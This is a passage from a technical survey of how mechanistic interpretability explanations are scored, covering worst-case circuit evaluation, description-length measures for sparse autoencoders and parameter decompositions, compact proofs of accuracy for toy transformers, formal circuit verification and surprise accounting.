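| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. About 28% of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, and 55% are only in the boxes circuit. It is largely two circuits put together, but a researcher couldn't tell this from its scores.

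The proposed solution is to group prompts by which edges seem to matter for them, then find a circuit for each group. This cleanly separated the different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups of prompts, so the method is not yet reliable for subtle differences.

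### The worst inputs

A circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts from its own task. For each of three published circuits, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* pairs 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and computes the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all one million pairs.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
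| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of less than one in two million. But this test is harsher than the usual one, because the replacement prompts could differ in the place and the object as well as the names. The high averages partly reflect this choice of replacements, and don't show that the circuits would do this badly in their original tests.

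The worst cases are useful mainly as clues to what a circuit has left out. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst combinations took their activations from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" even though the word didn't appear in the original prompt. Something outside the circuit evidently responds strongly to that name.

For the indirect object circuit, the worst prompts often involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but respond to these objects. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues' repair gave the general idea some support, since the heads they restored carry information about the object, and changing it often reversed the model's mistake. They didn't establish which property of the object matters. The 2024 test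 used only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

The Greater-Than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Those cases were also predictable, because they pair a prompt whose starting year is late in the century, such as one ending in 94, which leaves few valid answers, with activations from a prompt whose year ends in 01, which allows almost any. The correct predictions for the two prompts are very different, so the divergence can be large even if the circuit isn't missing a component.

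## Description length

A recovery score measures only accuracy, so a circuit that contains the whole network gets a perfect score. Description length also counts the length of the explanation itself, so it puts a small, rough explanation and a large, accurate one on the same scale. The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, under which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

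### Stating an explanation and correcting it

Imagine that a sender wants to tell a receiver how a network answered a list of prompts. The sender first states an explanation, which the receiver uses to predict the answers, and then lists the corrections. This message is a two-part code, and its length in bits is

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

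Suppose that there are 1,000 prompts and that the network answers "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest. Without an explanation, each answer costs one bit. If an explanation gets a fraction p of the answers wrong, an efficient code can list the errors in about H(p) bits per prompt, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table compares five explanations of a made-up network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each.

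| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Short rule, right on 95% of prompts | 50 | 286 | 336 |
| Longer rule, right on 99% | 300 | 81 | 381 |
| Lookup table of the answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The whole network | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |

Both trivial explanations score badly. Claiming that no part of the network matters saves no bits, and giving the whole network as the explanation takes 80 times as many bits as listing the answers. The lookup table, which causal scrubbing accepts as a legitimate restatement, also saves no bits. Surprise accounting, a later proposal, adds the same two quantities.

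The description of the network has a fixed length, however, while the corrections grow with the number of prompts. With a million prompts, the longer rule needs about 81,100 bits in total and the whole network still needs 80,000, so the trivial explanation is slightly shorter. Given enough data, a complete copy of the network is shorter than any explanation that makes mistakes.

Researchers can avoid this by setting a limit on the error in advance and looking for the simplest explanation within it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* because interpretability researchers, unlike ordinary statisticians, have the network itself and not just noisy data about it. The number of prompts then no longer determines the result, but someone has to choose the limit.

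### Compressing activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the principle to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. Here the message contains a network's activations instead of its answers. The autoencoder's encoder turns each activation into a short list of active units, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation. The sender transmits the decoder once and one list per token. For a long text, the lists make up most of the message, so the team counted only the lists.

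If L₀ of the D units in the dictionary are active on a token, and each active value takes B bits, the list costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which unit is active. A published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 units, of which about 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per value, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, as the paper acknowledges, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

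The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one unit is active at a time. The paper reports a description length of 13,993 bits per token for this dictionary, but that figure appears to come from multiplying B by log₂ D, where the formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, which is less than half the number needed to send the activations directly, and the ordinary autoencoder's advantage over this dictionary is much smaller than the paper reports. A better argument against the dictionary is that its decoder has to store a complete activation for every text, which makes it at least as long as the data it should compress.

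Leaving the decoder out of the count makes every wide dictionary's description look short, because doubling the number of units adds only one bit per active unit. Counted this way, a version of the GPT-2 autoencoder with 50,000 units would have the shorter description if it reduced the active units from 65 to 62.

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The team trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error (a mean squared error of 0.0150) and stored each active value in about 5 bits. They found the shortest description at an intermediate width:

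| Dictionary | What dominates the cost | What the units look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many units active | The values of the active units | Small fragments or diffuse patterns |
| Intermediate, shortest description | Neither | Pen strokes that several digits share |
| Wide, few units active | Saying which units are active | Nearly complete digits |

Choosing the sparsest autoencoder would have selected the memorised digits. The strokes are a more useful decomposition because they can be recombined. However, the team judged this by looking at the units and did not test it on people.

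Description length also helps judge when feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one unit with several narrower ones, is worthwhile. Suppose that two properties, A and B, each occur on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one unit for each, or three units for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-unit version always has fewer active units on average, so it always gets a better sparsity score. If A and B are independent, however, the three-unit version takes 0.95 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for two units. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-unit version takes only 0.69 bits, and splitting is worthwhile because "both" is now a common event.

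Compression alone doesn't make a description readable; a zip file, for example, is compact but unreadable to a person. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that a person must be able to understand each unit separately and explain the whole by adding up the explanations of the parts. A decoder that sums one vector per active unit meets the additive part of this condition, but the bit count doesn't measure whether a person can understand each vector.

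### Compressing weights

A short description of the activations still leaves out how the network computes them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore decomposes the weights, using a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original. Ideally, each component is simple and each input needs only a few of them. A person could then describe what the network does on an input by describing those components.

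Counting the bits exactly would be impractical, so APD minimises three substitutes. It penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. To keep few components active, it uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, runs the network with only the top few, and trains them to reproduce the original output. It measures each component's simplicity by the rank of its weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions they act on. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but one of rank 1 is the product of two vectors and takes only 1,536 numbers to specify. Rank is always a whole number, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and APD penalises a smooth function of the matrix's singular values instead.

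The team tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One represents 40 input features in 10 dimensions and should decompose into one component per feature. The components APD found pointed in almost the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too small. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD separated these too, though some components partly handled a second function, and more did this when the team spread the neurons over two layers. APD also took a lot of compute and needed extensive tuning, so it was suitable only for toy networks.

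Requiring components to sum to the original weights does not ensure that they explain the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition that gives every training input its own component, built only to produce the right output on that input. An extra component, which is never active, makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights. Each input then needs exactly one component and the outputs are perfect, but the decomposition is a lookup table that contains nothing about how the network works.

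To exclude such cases, the inactive components must be removable in any combination, fully or partially. The components in the lookup table fail this test because adding a few of them back changes the output. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 successor to APD, applied the test with random removals. It also restricted the components to rank 1 and trained a second network to predict which of them each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random removals were not enough, because an adversary could still find combinations that made the output worse than random.

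Their own version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds that adversary to the training. The second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each word position. VPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. VPD chooses r at random in one training objective and adversarially in another, and both penalise the KL divergence from the original output. Three further objectives keep the total importance low, penalise pieces that are important too often, and shrink whatever part of the weights the pieces leave out.

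The penalty on frequent use is the closest of these to a bit count. Rounding errors in a piece do damage every time the network uses it, so a piece used more often has to be stored more precisely. The extra bits grow with the logarithm of the frequency. If a piece is important at s positions, the penalty is s log₂(1 + s), which is 9,967 for one piece used 1,000 times and 8,969 in total for two pieces used 500 times each. This encourages VPD to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit in one rank-1 matrix. The team says it found the formula largely by trial and error and worked out the justification from information theory as additional support.

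They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they started with, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were active at each word position. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text, and those in attention layers usually span several heads.

| Pieces included | Loss | Share of training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
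| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Inactive pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Active pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Only the last row tests the short description itself, because the others include pieces that it leaves out. Its 12% is close to the 10% for the autoencoder spliced into GPT-4, but that autoencoder replaced a single layer, while VPD replaces the weights in every layer. The team could easily have gotten an almost perfect score in the last row by training on that measure directly, but chose not to because a decomposition's score can improve without it capturing more of the computation.

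The decomposition had limited robustness to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of this divergence is tolerable, since a strong enough adversary can exploit harmless noise. The team doesn't know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

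### How a poor explanation can be short

The length of a description depends on the language used, which the researcher chooses. For example, two units might represent "animal" and "bird", where half of all inputs involve an animal and half of those animals are birds. Sending "bird" and "other animal" as separate signals takes 1.62 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when an animal is present, takes 1.5. Both codes carry the same information, but the second favours explanations with a hierarchy.

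Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes any description length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. But that constant can easily exceed the few hundred bits by which two circuit explanations differ in length.

The methods for decomposing weights depend on the code as well. Rank is defined for one matrix at a time, so, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, APD may count the same computation as more complex if the network spreads it over several layers. VPD has an optional last step that groups its pieces into larger components by minimising

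$$\sum_i s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

Here k is the number of components, sᵢ is how often component i is active, and rᵢ is its total rank. The researcher sets α, the weight given to complexity. With 10,000 equally common pieces and α set to 1, two pieces are merged if one is active at least 13% of the time that the other is. With α set to 60, the threshold rises to about 90%. The team did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because the single pieces were readable enough.

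The shortest explanation can also change with the error limit. For the made-up network, it is the 300-bit rule if the limit is 1%, the 50-bit rule if the limit is 5%, and the empty explanation if the limit is 50%. VPD has no explicit limit, but the weights on its objectives serve the same purpose. Too much weight on keeping importance low gives a decomposition that reproduces the model badly, and too little leaves too many pieces active.

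Description length disfavors rare mechanisms because they can save bits on only a few prompts. If the 50-bit rule makes 50 errors in 1,000 prompts, a clause that fixes two of them saves about 9 bits, so adding it shortens the total description only if the clause takes fewer bits than that to state.

Zhang and colleagues added 63 head outputs to the indirect object circuit. On the 26,000 test prompts, the additions removed a net 31 disagreements with the model, which saves roughly 190 bits of corrections. Specifying which 63 of about 2,000 possible outputs to add takes around 400 bits. The repair would therefore increase the total description length on that test set but reduce it on one with 100,000 prompts and the same error rates, even though whether these heads are part of the mechanism doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

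Bushnaq and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. They argue that a description can leave out circuits whose effect appears only under very specific removals on very specific inputs, because it becomes much shorter and still predicts almost every case of interest. This is reasonable for a general account of a model, but risky for someone looking for a behaviour that occurs on only one in a million inputs.

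The team also concedes a more basic limitation, which is that a short list of active weights is "merely a proxy" for a short account of what the network does with them. The 205 active pieces at one position still contain at least 315,000 numbers, and they interact through nonlinear steps that the list doesn't describe. The team's diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. There is also no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so the team uses rank and frequency of use as stand-ins, with no reason to think they are the best ones.

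### When compression improves an explanation

A network may also compute something in a roundabout way. A simpler algorithm with the same outputs then needs no corrections and takes fewer bits to state, so a score based only on behaviour ranks it above the algorithm the network actually uses. Gauderis and colleagues try to prevent this by tying description length to the network's parts. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes a function. An explanation is faithful only if someone could use it to reconstruct what every box computes, not just the final output, to within a chosen error.

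They then divide the cost into three:

$$L = L(\text{diagram}) + \sum_{\text{boxes}} L(\text{function}) + L(\text{interpretation})$$

The representation cost covers the diagram and the functions, and a computer can calculate it once someone has chosen a code. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to translate those functions into terms a person understands, so it depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation.

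One example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight adds 8 bits to the description length, and each box or wire adds 16. Describing the classifier as a single box takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three boxes reduces this to 1,824, even though the colour box still receives a signal meant for the animal box. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 and leaves two separate mechanisms.

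The direction of the change depends on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire, although according to the paper the exact numbers matter less than the direction. If each box or wire added more than about 75 bits, the undivided classifier would have the shortest description of the three.

A smaller representation does not guarantee a better explanation, because the new boxes may be harder to understand. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, compression shortens the total description length exactly when the length of the representation falls by at least as much as the length of the interpretation rises. This follows from the definition of the total. Applying the criterion requires measuring the length of the interpretation, and the paper gives no way to do so.

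The paper instead identifies a condition that makes measurement unnecessary. If the code always gives a shorter length to the decomposition that is easier to interpret, compression can only help. Researchers might try to achieve this with a code that favours sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures. They would be hoping that people can understand most of the important things a capable network does, and that compression removes the rest. The proofs don't depend on this hope. If it is false for some network, the paper expects the search to find no shorter decomposition, so the failure would at least be visible. That expectation holds only if the code tracks ease of interpretation. With an ordinary code, like the one in the classifier example, the search could still find a decomposition that is shorter but harder to understand.

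The account also assumes that a compact diagram exists, citing a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be built from a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. The theorem doesn't imply that training produces such a structure or that researchers can find it.

Faithfulness ties an explanation to the network's own mechanism less closely than its definition suggests, because the researcher may first replace the network's diagram with a simpler one. In the strict version, the new diagram must preserve what each original box computes. The paper also allows a relaxed version that preserves only the overall function, to within some error. It notes that parts of the original network may then correspond to nothing in the new diagram. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to the new diagram while describing an algorithm that the network doesn't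 use.

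## Compact proofs and the bounds they give

Description length depends on a code that the researcher chooses. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures computation instead. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input, so the paper turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. A good explanation gives a short proof with b close to the true accuracy.

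### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs b, and a mathematical argument, written once, that this output never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever network the program reads. The record of running the program is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

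Two such proofs need no explanation of the network. A program can output 0 without looking at the weights, which is a correct but uninformative lower bound, or it can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it allows a better trade-off between the tightness of the bound and the computation required. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability work, treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of accuracy and the computation the proof requires as a measure of simplicity. The two measures are kept separate, whereas a two-part code adds a similar pair together.

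The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces each unexplained activation with the value that hurts performance most. This prevents errors on different inputs from cancelling out, which can happen in a recovery score. If the explanation is false, the guarantee still holds, but b is lower because the program has to assume the worst about more of the network.

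### A network that finds the largest number

The team tested the idea on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K numbers and outputs the largest. The main experiments use four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. With much longer sequences, there would have been too many inputs to run them all. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. The team trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

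All the networks solve the task in much the same way. The head attends far more to large numbers than to small ones, and copies the attended numbers to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Average accuracy didn't fall when the team zero-ablated the effect of position on attention. A direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, also contributes little.

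In the sequence 3, 10, 49, 50, for example, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and most of the rest to 49. Copying a number raises its logit by about 22 relative to the others, so the logit for 50 is higher than the logit for 49 by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) × 22 ≈ 12. In the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, the three copies of 49 together get almost as much attention as 50 does, and the difference shrinks to about 1.5.

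### Three proofs of the same fact

Running the network on every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy.

The next proof uses the structure of the circuit. The network's output is a sum of separate contributions, which can be calculated from five tables. Two tables give the attention scores for each number and each position, two give the effect of copying each number and each position, and one gives the direct effect of the last number. The head copies a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst item in it. If the network failed on 30, 50, 10, 7, it would therefore also fail on some simpler sequence containing only the 50, the final 7 and copies of one other number, such as 30, 50, 30, 7.

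The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order for each. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input and still certifies an accuracy of 95.3%.

A proof that uses less compute can't go through every combination of three numbers. For each largest number and last number, it considers all the numbers at least some gap below the largest. It combines the most attention that any of them could attract with the most harmful output that any of them could add, even if no single number does both. It counts any sequence with a number inside the gap as wrong, which alone can lower the bound substantially. With a gap of 5 throughout, the bound could not exceed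 (60/64)⁴, or 77%.

The low-rank version of this proof also avoids calculating the full 64 × 64 table of attention scores. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. In this table, the largest piece is about 620 times as large as the next, because attention depends almost entirely on the value of the number attended to. The program calculates the largest piece exactly and bounds the rest.

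| Proof | Approximate operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, full attention table | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with the error bounded by singular values alone | 2²² | 28.4% |

The low-rank proof takes about an eighth as many operations as the cubic proof. It takes slightly more than the sub-cubic proof that computes the full table, because the saving applies to only one of the tables and is small in a network this size.

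The advantage of a compact proof over running every input grows quickly with sequence length. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an accuracy of at least 88.4%. Testing a random sample of inputs also gives a good estimate of such a network's accuracy, and the team used this method to arrive at 99.5%. But that estimate doesn't use an explanation of the network, so it can't show whether an explanation is any good.

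### Cost, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The strategies were running every input, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants that bound the errors in different ways. To measure how much understanding a strategy uses, they counted the numbers it has to look up in the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Running every input requires 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The five tables in the cubic proof contain 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴, and the low-rank proof requires about 2¹².

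Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. This correlation is partly unavoidable, because a program has to perform at least one operation on every number it looks up. The parts of the proof that the team could not shorten are more informative. They found no efficient way to bound the copying step and had to multiply out its whole matrix. They attribute this partly to a gap in their explanation, which doesn't cover how the network copies 64 different numbers using only 32 dimensions.

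They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same compute. The low-rank proof treats the attention table as rank 1, an approximation that is more accurate in some networks than in others. The bound was tighter in networks where the approximation was more accurate. For one group of strategies, the fitted bound rises by about 5 percentage points as the ratio of the table's largest rank-1 piece to its next largest grows from 490 to 750. The fit accounts for 41% of the variation between networks.

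Across different kinds of proof, however, those that use the most understanding give the loosest bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A more compressed description of a network usually loses more detail, even if it is the best description of that length. The bounds of two explanations are therefore comparable only if their proofs take about the same amount of compute to check.

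### Small errors at their worst

The low-rank proof removes the large pieces of the attention table and has to bound what remains. The table is a product of four matrices, so the remainder is a product too. In the units Gross and colleagues use for one network they analyzed, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7.

| How to bound the remainder | Largest possible difference between two scores |
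|---|---|
| Multiply out the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out and use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | 43 |

The remainder changes attention by about a quarter as much as a step from one number to the next does. The only bound in the table that avoids multiplying out the matrices allows a change of more than six steps, so a proof that uses it can't rule out that the network attends more to 44 than to 50.

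The gap arises because the last method assumes that the errors in all four matrices line up in the most harmful way. They don't, but the explanation doesn't show why. Similarly, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but someone who can't show that they are independent has to allow for 100. The team calls errors like these structureless noise and suspects that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they don't compound. If so, the problem would get worse with every layer. The team suggests replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case.

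A largely correct explanation can therefore get a vacuous bound. The direct path in these networks does contribute little. But a proof that approximates it by a low-rank piece and bounds the remainder using singular values alone certifies an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better bound on the same remainder raises this to 63.3% without changing the explanation.

### Two published explanations that gave no bound

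*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare competing explanations. The networks it studies learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Each network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

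Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued instead that each neuron sorts permutations into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and that the network uses these classes to narrow down the answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either explanation. The matrix explanation barely describes how the neurons carry out the multiplication. They could write a proof from the explanation based on classes, but the proof's lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks they trained. That explanation specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel but puts few limits on the neuron's other values, so the proof has to assume the worst case for them.

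Their own explanation specifies more of the weights. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a set whose members the permutations only rearrange. For five objects, one such set consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. If the neurons cover every pair and have the right weights, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. Running this idealised network on one input therefore checks it on all 14,400.

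The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from those of the idealised one. If the idealised network's lead on an input is larger than this distance, the real network must also be right. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

The average bound was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a bound close to 100% and most of the others got 0%. Many of the networks with poor bounds didn't fit the explanation. In some, a vector varied across the neurons in a group when it should have been the same for all of them, and in others some of the pairs were missing. The 55% of networks with neither fault had an average bound of 91.7%.

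That last figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because the team identified the faults by looking at networks that had already failed. But there is some independent evidence that the faults are real. The networks with a varying vector also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In these cases, the team learned something new about the networks from the failed proofs.

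A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, as the account based on classes shows. The classes exist, and the new explanation implies them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also concede that the way they turned the account into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation. By contrast, when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the account based on classes, the results pointed in the same direction even on a network where the account couldn't be true.

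### Adding numbers by estimating an area

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a network with an MLP block. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had described the network's algorithm in terms of waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues (2023) identified what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that in some networks the MLP doubles the frequency of its input. Both groups established this by running the MLP on every pair of numbers, which is exact but takes no less computation than checking the network without any explanation of the MLP.

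Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons double the frequency. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a wave of frequency k, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The weights fit this account closely, since the angle in a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the angle in its input.

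The curve can't be steeper than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the result holds for every input at once. For the four main frequencies in one network, the proof limits the estimate's error to 48–70% of the integral's size, while the real error is 3–5%. The proof is loose partly because rectangles that are too large cancel out neighboring ones that are too small, and the team found no efficient way to account for this.

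These figures bound the error in one part of the network, so they don't guarantee the network's accuracy on the task. The team counts any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, which is a generous baseline. They also trained networks from 150 other seeds. Among the cases that fitted the explanation well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The result looks more impressive against 100% than against 85%, and loss recovered depends on the choice of baseline in the same way.

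### Circuits with a guarantee

Some later work instead proves that a circuit agrees with the full network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study image networks, whose inputs can vary continuously. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every image within a distance ε of a chosen set. They call it patching-robust if, for a fixed image, its output stays within δ of the network's when the excluded components are set to any activations they could take on a continuous region of inputs. An ordinary ablation test covers only some of those activations.

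To prove input robustness, they join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image. Existing software for verifying neural networks then bounds the difference between the two outputs. Circuits they found by sampling inputs in the usual way could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to an image.

They combine these guarantees with several definitions of a minimal circuit, and their toy example shows how far apart the definitions are. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes, and its output is the XOR of all the nodes:

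| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a circuit that fails if any one of them is removed, but still works if 2 and 3 are removed together. Nodes 2 and 4 form a circuit that fails if either or both are removed. Node 1 alone is smaller and works just as well. A search that starts from the whole network and removes single nodes until none can go would find none of these circuits. It would remove only node 6 and then stop, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. The number of checks in such a search can grow with the square of the network's size, and each check may require a proof that takes a lot of compute.

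All four circuits match the network on every possible input, even though their mechanisms differ. Proving this agreement removes the uncertainty of testing on a sample, but it doesn't distinguish the circuits or show which nodes produce the output when the whole network runs. Unlike the compact-proof approach, the score also ignores how much computation it takes to check the proof, so a circuit doesn't score higher for making the network easier to reason about.

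### How a poor explanation can get a good bound

A tight bound alone is no evidence of understanding, because running the network on every input gives the tightest possible bound. On small tasks this is also fast, taking 2.20 seconds for the permutation networks. Low compute alone is no evidence either, since reporting a bound of 0 takes no computation. Readers need to know both the bound and the compute used to prove it, and as with circuit size and recovery, there is no agreed rule for trading one off against the other.

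A proof may give a fairly tight bound and take fairly little compute to check, yet contain little about the mechanism. The argument behind the cubic proof applies to one-layer, attention-only transformers, whatever they have learned. It certifies 95.3% accuracy without using the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers, because the program reads the attention scores from a table. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs contain hardly any mechanism until the low-rank version. Even that version doesn't depend on attention rising steadily with the size of the number, which is central to their explanation.

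Large margins also make a crude explanation sufficient. On the sequence 3, 10, 49, 50, the correct answer's logit leads by about 12, so an explanation could misjudge that lead by 10 and still be enough to prove that the network is right. Because the theorem covers only whether the correct answer has the largest logit, an explanation can be badly wrong about the network's confidence without weakening the bound. It also never has to account for the network's mistakes, because a lower bound on accuracy counts a sequence that the network gets wrong the same way as one that the proof can't handle. The method can be extended to loss or to upper bounds, which would reveal some of these faults.

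Finally, better mathematics can improve a score without improving the explanation. Suppose that a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f rises from 0 to 10 as y changes while g falls from 0 to −10, so the sum is always 0. Minimising f and g separately and adding the results gives −10, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Moving the shared part of f into g before minimising gives the correct answer, 0. This trick, applied to the sub-cubic proof for Max-of-K, raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. Another trick bounds the differences within each row of a matrix product without multiplying out the matrices, which saves computation in any network built from matrices. Both tricks help the proof use existing knowledge of the network, but neither adds a claim about how the network finds the largest number.

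## Surprise accounting

Compact proofs give loose bounds on complicated networks because they must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported that work but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes estimating a network's performance instead of proving a bound on it, and scoring the explanation behind the estimate in bits.

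### Estimates that later evidence can overturn

Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because they know of no structure that favours any digit. Proving that no such structure exists is much harder. According to ARC, proving things about networks is difficult for the same reason when the proof must bound structureless noise.

A heuristic explanation relies instead on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The researcher works out a best guess from the connections known so far, such as that one in ten digits of π is a zero, and can revise it if someone later finds more structure.

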